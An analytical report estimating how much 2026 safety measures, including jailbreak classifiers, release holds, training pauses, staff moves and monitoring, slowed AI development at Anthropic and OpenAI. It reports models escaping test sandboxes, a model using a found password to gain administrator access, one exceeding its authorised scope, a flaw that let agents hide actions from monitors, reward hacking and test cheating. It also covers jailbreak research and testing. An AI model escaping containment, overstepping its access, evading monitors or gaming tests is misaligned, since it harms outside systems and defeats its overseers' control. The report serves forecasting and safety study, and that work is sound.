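METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much losing AI's help would delay progress. If AI accounts for just over half of the acceleration at Anthropic, progress without it would run at about 1.45 times the old rate instead of 1.9, or 76% of the present pace. A milestone 13.5 months away would arrive about four months late. If AI accounts for all of the acceleration, progress would return to the old rate and the delay would be about 12 months. The same range is an upper limit on the delay from rules that only restrict AI's role in research, such as a waiting period before a new model may take part. These estimates assume that a given slowdown on Anthropic's index would slow the growth of time horizons equally.

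Forecasters can easily count AI's help twice. The doubling time of four months comes from recent data, so it already includes whatever AI contributed in that period. A forecaster who divides it by 1.9 assumes a further acceleration that METR did not measure.

A limit may also prevent AI progress from accelerating without slowing it down. This causes no delay relative to a forecast that keeps the doubling time at four months, but it does relative to one in which AI makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last. In the accelerating forecast, the time horizon grows from 16 hours to a working month in 12.0 months and to a working year in 20.8 months, compared with 13.5 and 27.9 months at a constant doubling time. A bottleneck that prevented the acceleration from the start would therefore delay the first milestone by about a month and a half and the second by about seven months.

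## The cost of defending models against jailbreaks and misuse

Developers try to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud, and some forecasters expect this work to slow AI development. The argument is that misuse becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, so developers hold back releases until they have stronger safeguards. Building and running those safeguards takes researchers, compute and revenue away from work on capabilities, which then improve more slowly. There is good evidence that misuse becomes more dangerous, and Anthropic did hold back releases in 2026. The evidence that safeguards divert resources and slow progress is weaker, because the safeguards with published figures now use few resources and research mostly continued while customers waited.

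### More capable models and worse misuse

In May 2025, Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. The company could not rule out that the model would help someone make one, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any previous model, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*.

By 2026, some attackers were letting models run much of a cyberattack. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes systems of AI agents that attacked several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. One China-linked operation hit about 50 organisations. *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (The Indian Express, 2026) cautions that these accounts are Anthropic's own and cover the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.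 People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious attacks they directed every step. More autonomous models have made attacks cheaper, but have not clearly increased the worst damage an attacker can do.

Jailbreaks also used to make models less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Newer models seem to lose much less. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models' safeguards, cites recent Anthropic research in which the loss almost disappeared, in a podcast interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* If he is right, someone who jailbreaks a current model gets nearly everything it can do, so good safeguards become more important with each new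 model.

### How classifiers work and what they cost

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifier system. An input classifier scores each request, and an output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, stopping the answer if the score passes a threshold. To train both, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

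Classifiers built to block jailbreaks added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one additional refusal per 260 requests. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than the version with the 23.7% overhead, so the testing is weak evidence of how secure that version was. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak against the first generation during a programme that paid people to look for them.

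Cunningham and colleagues set out to make the successor both harder to fool and cheaper. They replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the answer together with the request. This worked better but needed 50% more compute than the first generation. To cut the cost, they put a cheap check in front, so that the expensive classifier sees only suspicious cases. The average cost of checking a request is then

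cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the fraction of requests that reach the second. In an intermediate version, the first check was a classifier a third as expensive as the second, and it passed on about 10% of requests. If c₂ is 1, the cost was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The final version uses a probe as the first check. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the protected model has already produced while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. It passed on 5.5% of requests, which lowered the cost to about 0.055, an eighth of the intermediate version's.

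| System | Compute overhead relative to first generation | High-risk jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives an overhead of 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The drop in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic suggests. The company reports an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested a first-generation system, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop in their comparison was only about a third.

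The improvement in security is also uncertain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, which produced one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. At the first generation's rate, they would have found three or four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

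Both papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Preventing misuse in cybersecurity may cost more, because malicious code can look much like legitimate code. In biology, a developer can block a wide range of harmless questions related to the dangerous ones. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. He thinks developers cannot restrict coding requests as broadly, because coding agents bring in much of their revenue.

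### What the overhead takes from research

Serving paying customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the classifiers run on all of that traffic, their share of the company's total compute is

share of total = share spent on customers × overhead

At the first generation's overhead of 23.7%, this is 6.4% of the total. At 1% it is about 0.3%.

Suppose Anthropic takes all of this compute from training, research and internal use, which account for about two thirds of its total compute. The older classifiers would then take up nearly 10% of its research compute. Anthropic's compute spending has been doubling about every six months, so its research compute would be about four weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. The newer classifiers would put it about one day behind. These are one-off delays, and later milestones would probably slip by less, because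 compute is only one of the inputs to progress.

The classifiers would have to use far more compute to delay AI development noticeably. If models needed a large classifier for every coding request, the overhead could return to 20 or 30%, but even then the delay would be about a month.

### Resistance to jailbreaks over time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on his team's work at AISI, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, over 40 times as long.

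Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate engineering, such as classifiers and extra training against attacks. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the difference was far too small to explain a fortyfold increase. Davies's evidence suggests that developers have to keep spending money on safeguards, rather than getting better ones at little cost as models become more capable.

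The increase applies only where developers have made that effort. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI still jailbroke every model it tried, and Davies expects attackers to keep improving too. He acknowledges that his measure is rough. Experts who already know a company's defences will also work faster than most criminals.

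In 2026, FAR.AI tested four models against about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each costing less than $300 to find. Gleave calls the test a minimum standard because it left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

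Gleave doubted for much of his career that anyone could solve this problem. He now thinks that, with the right technology, defenders have the advantage in preventing models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. But he estimates that safeguards take roughly a year to develop before they are ready for customers. A developer can do this work while training the next model and reuse much of it later. It is most likely to delay a release when a model suddenly becomes dangerous in a field where the developer has no mature safeguards.

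### Releases held back in 2026

This seems to have happened with Claude Mythos. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a general release, so in April 2026 it gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has stricter safeguards and was meant for the public. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

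The four-month hold probably delayed the public frontier by less than four months, because competitors were catching up. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, for example, the hold delayed the public frontier by three months and left Anthropic a month behind.

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government intervened. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, unless they had an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*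 (2026).

The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

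Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of tests. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and that users had already found the model too restrictive. Blocking harmless requests can keep costing a developer business after the model returns, even when the fix itself was quick.

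On 30 November, Amodei announced another hold, but accounts differ on how much it covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a delay to only some frontier models, until Anthropic has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. The narrower account fits better with Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Outsiders cannot calculate the delay without knowing which models are held and when they were originally due for release.

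| Release | Who delayed it | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Hacking abilities | About four months |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Reported jailbreak | 19 days |
| Newer frontier models | Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse not yet strong enough | Unknown |

Other developers don't always wait. FAR.AI found its hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models that xAI and Google had already released.

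### Whether research continued during the delays

Anthropic's research does not seem to have slowed while it held back Mythos. The acceleration METR measured at the company covers the whole hold. The company then finished training three more models between July and October that it had not released to the public. The four-month hold probably caused almost no delay to a milestone that a model only has to reach in a laboratory.

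The Fable 5 order could have affected research more directly, because it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, but researchers who lost access would have had to use older models for up to 19 days. It is unclear how many had relied on the new models.

The latest hold may also have slowed internal work. Scripps News reports that Amodei described "costly delays" in launching models internally as well as commercially. An internal delay affects laboratory milestones more than a commercial one does, because researchers have to wait longer to use a better model to build the next one. Business Today reports that Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next big training run for security and alignment reasons, though smaller-scale research is continuing.

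Delayed releases can also slow research by reducing revenue. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure for any one delay. Anthropic buys compute so far ahead that revenue lost in 2026 would mainly affect research from late 2027. The money it raised by selling shares in November makes even that effect unlikely unless it holds models back for much longer.

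### Time for testing before release

Safety testers often have to fit their work around a model's launch, which suggests that testing does not regularly determine release dates. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model. They often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests before the release.

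This suggests that outside testing rarely determines when a model is released, though the evidence is one news report based on some testers' experience. Developers also do their own testing and can give selected organisations more time. Before launching Fable 5, for example, Anthropic had its own teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations test the safeguards for thousands of hours over several weeks.

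Thousands of hours of testing can be finished quickly if many people test at once. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers, which is about 43 working weeks for one person, but 43 people could do the same work in about a week. A serious flaw found near the end of testing can delay a release, because the developer then has to fix it and test again.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to avoid such delays. According to TIME, Anthropic argues that its safety policy encourages it to build adequate safeguards in time because the release of dangerous models depends on them. The company can also change the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic did not keep a 2023 promise to define the next safety level, including its warning signs, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was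 outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked.

Testing could slow research more if it happened earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model can do harm during training or internal tests, so checking it just before public release is too late. If developers had to finish testing before their own researchers could use a model, each extra week of testing would delay research as well as sales.

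### How many researchers do this work

The largest unknown is how many of the researchers working on safeguards would otherwise improve capabilities. The 29 names on Cunningham and colleagues' paper are a poor guide to the size of the team. The paper credits six people with developing the probes and classifiers. About half of the 29 worked on infrastructure and monitoring, and others managed or advised. Some may have spent a small part of their time on the project, while people who handle jailbreak reports or investigate misuse may not be listed at all. Anthropic's recent transfers of staff to safety and security are also a poor measure, because they cover much more than misuse.

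The effect of moving staff to safeguards is easier to estimate. Suppose a developer moves 5% of its research staff from capabilities to safeguards, labour and compute have equal weights in research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research output falls to √0.95, or 97.5%, of its former level. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall pace falls by about 1.3%, and a milestone 13.5 months away arrives five days late. Moving 20% of the staff would delay it by about three weeks. An elasticity of 0.5 gives almost the same results, because the elasticity has little effect when the change in labour is small.

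These estimates assume that the researchers who move to safeguards are average. Safeguards need some of the same skills as capability work, such as training models and running them efficiently, and a developer may have few people who are very good at either. Moving the best of them could slow capability research more than moving the same number of average researchers. But some safety specialists would not have worked on capabilities anyway, so assigning them to safeguards takes no one away from capability research. A useful disclosure would therefore give the number of staff on misuse safeguards and the teams they came from.

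## Training pauses and staff moved to safety and security

AI models can do harm before release, during training and testing. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. Both companies paused some training to improve their defences, and Anthropic began moving well over 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These steps can slow AI development more directly than a late release, because they interrupt work on the next model. The pauses so far have lasted weeks, and a good deal of research continued during them. Permanent changes, such as constant monitoring of training runs, may cause more delay over several years.

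### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

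OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so an outsider who counted the days until the announcement would have thought the pause lasted three times as long as it did.

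Late in September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The cancellation doesn't show that research stopped. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed soon afterwards.

Anthropic's pause in RL had a similar cause. An error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems. One kept working on an impossible task until it found a stored password, which it used to gain administrator access to someone else's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In a post on 31 August, the company described the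 RL pause as several weeks long.

In the longest delay, Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the decision. Amodei wants time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and to improve its alignment.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Length | What continued | Stated reason | Source |
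|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and products | Hugging Face attack and more capable models | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | At least ten days | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence of alignment needed | OpenAI |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Training of unreleased models | Models had reached real systems during tests | NDTV |
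| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests by AI agents | A model had gained internet access | The Tribune |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Work on a newer version | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Reuters |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Protection of weights and better alignment | Mathur |

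### How much of OpenAI's research continued

OpenAI stresses in its newsletter *pacing our model development* that the August measures did not pause all research, training or products. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities at the highest level in its safety policy, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported in September that the chips allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after this restriction, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

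These percentages are enough to work out the change in the total. If A was the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and O the allocation to all others, then

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work had therefore taken about a quarter of the compute in question, and the total fell by only about 2%.

Total compute is a poor measure of lost research, however, because researchers may learn less about the next model from an experiment on an older one. If an hour of compute on other models was worth as much as an hour on Astra, OpenAI lost 2% of its RL research that week. If it was worth half as much, the loss was 14%, and if it was worth nothing, 59%. In the middle case, OpenAI would have lost only about a day of RL research from a week under the restriction.

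The July shutdown probably slowed capability research more. OpenAI reports that its RL compute fell sharply after 20 July, but gives no percentage. Most of the Astra-class RL work between then and 6 August tested improvements to safety and security, so even the chips that stayed in use did less capability research than usual.

OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total. If all of the company's progress had stopped for that time, it would reach later milestones 25 days late. If half of its progress came from work that continued, the delay would be about 12 days. The lower figure is more plausible because smaller training runs, experiments and work on other models all continued.

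Recurring pauses would slow the overall pace of progress. OpenAI paused RL training on its best models for 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, or about a third of the time. If that pattern lasted and half of progress was unaffected, the overall pace would fall by 17%, and a milestone 13.5 months away would arrive nearly three months late. Ten weeks is too short to establish such a pattern, but further incidents are plausible. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

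### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. The frontier advances 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 1.6 points in six weeks. That is most of the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic could lose a lead of that size during the delay. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to the Associated Press account published by WPXI.

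If every later stage takes as long as planned, a model whose pretraining starts six weeks late will arrive six weeks late. But Anthropic can recover some of the time. Its compute spending has been doubling about every six months, which would give it about 17% more compute after six weeks. If it could use all the extra compute to speed up a run planned to last three months, the run would take about two weeks less, and the model would arrive about four weeks late. Researchers can also use the wait to improve the training method, or to do more RL on models that are already pretrained.

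Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that partial pauses leave much of its research intact. Its pause in higher-risk RL environments did not prevent two training runs, which took place between August and October according to The Indian Express. These runs may have finished later than planned, and the models may have missed some useful training. The postponed run could matter more than the RL pause because later training builds on the base model it produces.

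Anthropic has also added a check that will continue after January. Before using each significant algorithmic advance in training, staff now assess how it affects safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting model. If the check takes a week and researchers do other work meanwhile, it barely slows development. If Anthropic rejects an efficient method because it makes a model's reasoning too hard to follow, the company needs more compute to reach the same capability for as long as the rejection lasts.

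### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, before Amodei's essay of 30 November, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft. Tech Trenches treats this and the move from November to January as the same delay. That is probably right, so adding them together would probably count one delay twice.

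The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This warning is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because a prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The prospectus's statement that Anthropic had already postponed a run is much stronger evidence, because a company can face legal action over a false statement of fact in a prospectus.

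Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted investors to see it as normal. Amodei, by contrast, had an incentive to emphasise those sacrifices in his essay about slowing down. Both documents describe a delay of more than a month, which makes that length more credible than if only one did.

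### The cost of moving researchers

Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. The two groups total roughly 150 people. In August, Anthropic also reassigned 150 product engineers, but they should not count as lost researchers because product engineers mostly build the software that customers use.

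The effect on research depends on how many capability researchers Anthropic has and how strongly output responds to their number. If m of N researchers move, the time needed for what used to be a year's research is

months = 12 / (1 − m/N)^a

When a is 1, output is proportional to labour. When a is 0.5, it is proportional to the square root of labour, as in the earlier examples with equal weights, fixed compute and an elasticity of 1.

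Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. That total includes administrative and other non-research staff, and there seems to be no public count of capability researchers. The table therefore uses several possible counts, with the whole workforce as an upper limit.

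| Capability researchers before the move | Share that moves | Months for a year's research, square root | Months for a year's research, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| 5,300 (all employees) | 2.8% | 12.2 | 12.3 |

The size of the research staff affects the result as much as the choice of formula does. If Anthropic had 1,000 capability researchers, moving the staff would cut research output by 7.8% under the square-root rule, so a year's research would take 13 months. If only half of overall progress came from software, the overall pace would fall by 3.9%, and a milestone 13.5 months away would arrive about two and a half weeks late. If output were proportional to labour instead, it would arrive about a month late. If the staff returned to their old teams after six months, later milestones would slip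 by only one or two weeks.

These estimates are probably too low because they treat all researchers as equally productive. Anthropic is moving some team leaders, whose absence can slow the colleagues who stay. It is also taking people mainly from a few teams. If the pretraining team becomes the bottleneck, spare researchers on other teams may not be able to do its work.

Hiring helps offset the loss of research staff. Anthropic's workforce has doubled about every eight and a half months since the end of 2024. If its research staff grew at the same rate, losing 15% of them would set research labour back about two months. But new employees need time to learn the company's systems, and few could replace a senior leader.

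AI agents make headcount a less reliable measure of research labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. At Anthropic, Claude wrote 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was 45 times its 2024 level, Mint reports. Code output overstates the gain in research, but agents do a large part of the work.

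How much moving staff slows capability research depends on whether it also loses the work of their agents. If Anthropic had OpenAI's ratio of agents to people, an agent's day was worth as much as a person's, and all the agents stayed on capability research, moving 15% of the people would remove only 3.7% of the labour. A year's research would then take 12.2 months. But if each researcher directs a fixed number of agents, the move would remove 15% of the labour, and the same research would take 13 months. Evidence from OpenAI supports the longer estimate for now, because people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

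### Security inside the research environment

A developer has to protect its research systems from outsiders who might steal weights and methods, and from its own models, which might reach systems they have no permission to use. Some of the work, such as moving experiments to secure computers, is done once, but the new restrictions remain and can slow researchers every day.

OpenAI says its move to stricter controls has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. Any work that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the code does. OpenAI has also separated risky work from the internet, so that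 breaking into one service should not be enough to reach it.

As of mid-August, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra experiments to the new environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so capability researchers probably waited longer than the average for all projects.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own, because a flaw in a widely used program can expose every company that relies on it. OpenAI's tests found such a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but had not released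 a new version.

Neither company has published how much time its researchers lose to the new restrictions. If waiting for permissions and extra security steps took half an hour of an eight-hour day, a developer would lose 6.25% of its research labour. Under the square-root rule, with software accounting for half of progress, this would delay a milestone 13.5 months away by about a week. The delay would be longer if the restrictions also left chips idle or kept teams from sharing results.

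NDTV reports that OpenAI now bars internet access while training frontier models. Models can still practise code and mathematics offline, but training an agent to research a topic or buy something online requires a copy or simulation of the relevant websites. Building these takes time, and skills learned on them may not transfer fully to live websites. The restriction is therefore more likely to delay a milestone that involves dealing with the public than one in software engineering.

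### The compute needed for monitoring

OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between types of work. Classifiers first check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round the safeguards.

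This overhead is about 20 times that of Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers, as a share of the work each system checks. OpenAI requires the checks whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in RL training or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for anything else. Much of the overhead therefore falls directly on research.

The total compute that monitoring adds depends on what share of OpenAI's research compute goes to the inference it monitors, which the company has not published. If that share is half, monitoring adds 10% to the compute that a given amount of research requires. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments has grown three- to fourfold a year, or doubled about every six and a half months. At that rate, a 10% increase in requirements puts research compute about four weeks behind, and a 20% increase about seven weeks. Later milestones would be delayed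 by less, because they also depend on other inputs.

The lag stays constant only while the overhead does. If more capable models require more monitoring per unit of work, both grow. If the overhead rose from 10% to 30% over two years, research compute would fall a further log₂(1.3/1.1), or 0.24, doublings behind, adding about seven weeks to the lag.

False alarms can also interrupt research. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A training run that stops for four hours a week would lose 2.4% of its time. Outsiders would need to know how often the alarms go off and how long the pauses last to estimate how much time is actually lost.

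### Safety work that improves models

Some alignment work makes models more capable, or at least more useful. OpenAI is currently trying to reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward during training without doing the task properly. A model rewarded for tampering with a test learns to tamper with tests, so a better grader makes training more effective as well as safer. Reward hacking also affects tests of what a model can do. METR had difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated.

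An older example is training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models follow people's intentions. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT research, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows that alignment work can improve a model's answers as much as a great deal of extra compute. The experiment measured people's preferences on the kinds of request that customers sent, so the smaller model wasn't necessarily better at everything.

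Some safety and security work can also help capabilities research. Better graders and more honest models can do this, but protecting weights from theft doesn't change the model's abilities. If a third of Anthropic's 150 transferred staff did work that was half as useful for capabilities as their old jobs, and the rest did work that didn't help at all, the company would lose the equivalent of 125 researchers instead of 150. If it started with 1,000 researchers, a year's research would then take 12.8 months instead of 13.0. The benefit would have to be larger than this to change a forecast much.

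AI systems can also do some of the safety and security work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the problems and restarted training within 11 days. Claude is also helping Anthropic write in-house replacements for outside software.

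This should shorten later pauses, but agents use compute that could go to research, and people still have to decide whether the repairs are good enough to restart training. More capable agents will also find more flaws. Fixing these flaws makes the systems safer, but it may lengthen a pause if the company has promised not to resume training until the repairs are complete.

### Checking whether a delay was real

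Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pretraining delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is enough. The blog also points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out as usual, in September and November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost much, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

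The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic postponed something, but weaker evidence that the run would otherwise have started in November. Late chips, a software fault or an unfinished dataset could have delayed the run anyway, in which case the safety work delayed it by less than six weeks.

Six weeks of progress is much smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score, so public test scores will not settle the question. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans could do better by comparing the original schedule with chip delivery dates, records of unfinished engineering work and logs of how the company used the chips during the delay. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get some internal records, but it ended on 29 October, before the run was due to begin.

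The date when Anthropic could have trained the model also matters less for forecasting the frontier if rivals keep training. OpenAI restarted its frontier training a month before Anthropic's run was due to begin, so the two companies' main pauses did not overlap.

### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

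Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the effect on capability research would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute. If a developer's compute grows 3.5-fold a year, it is 43 times as large after three years, and a fifth of the original amount is less than 0.5% of the new total. The exact share would depend on whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

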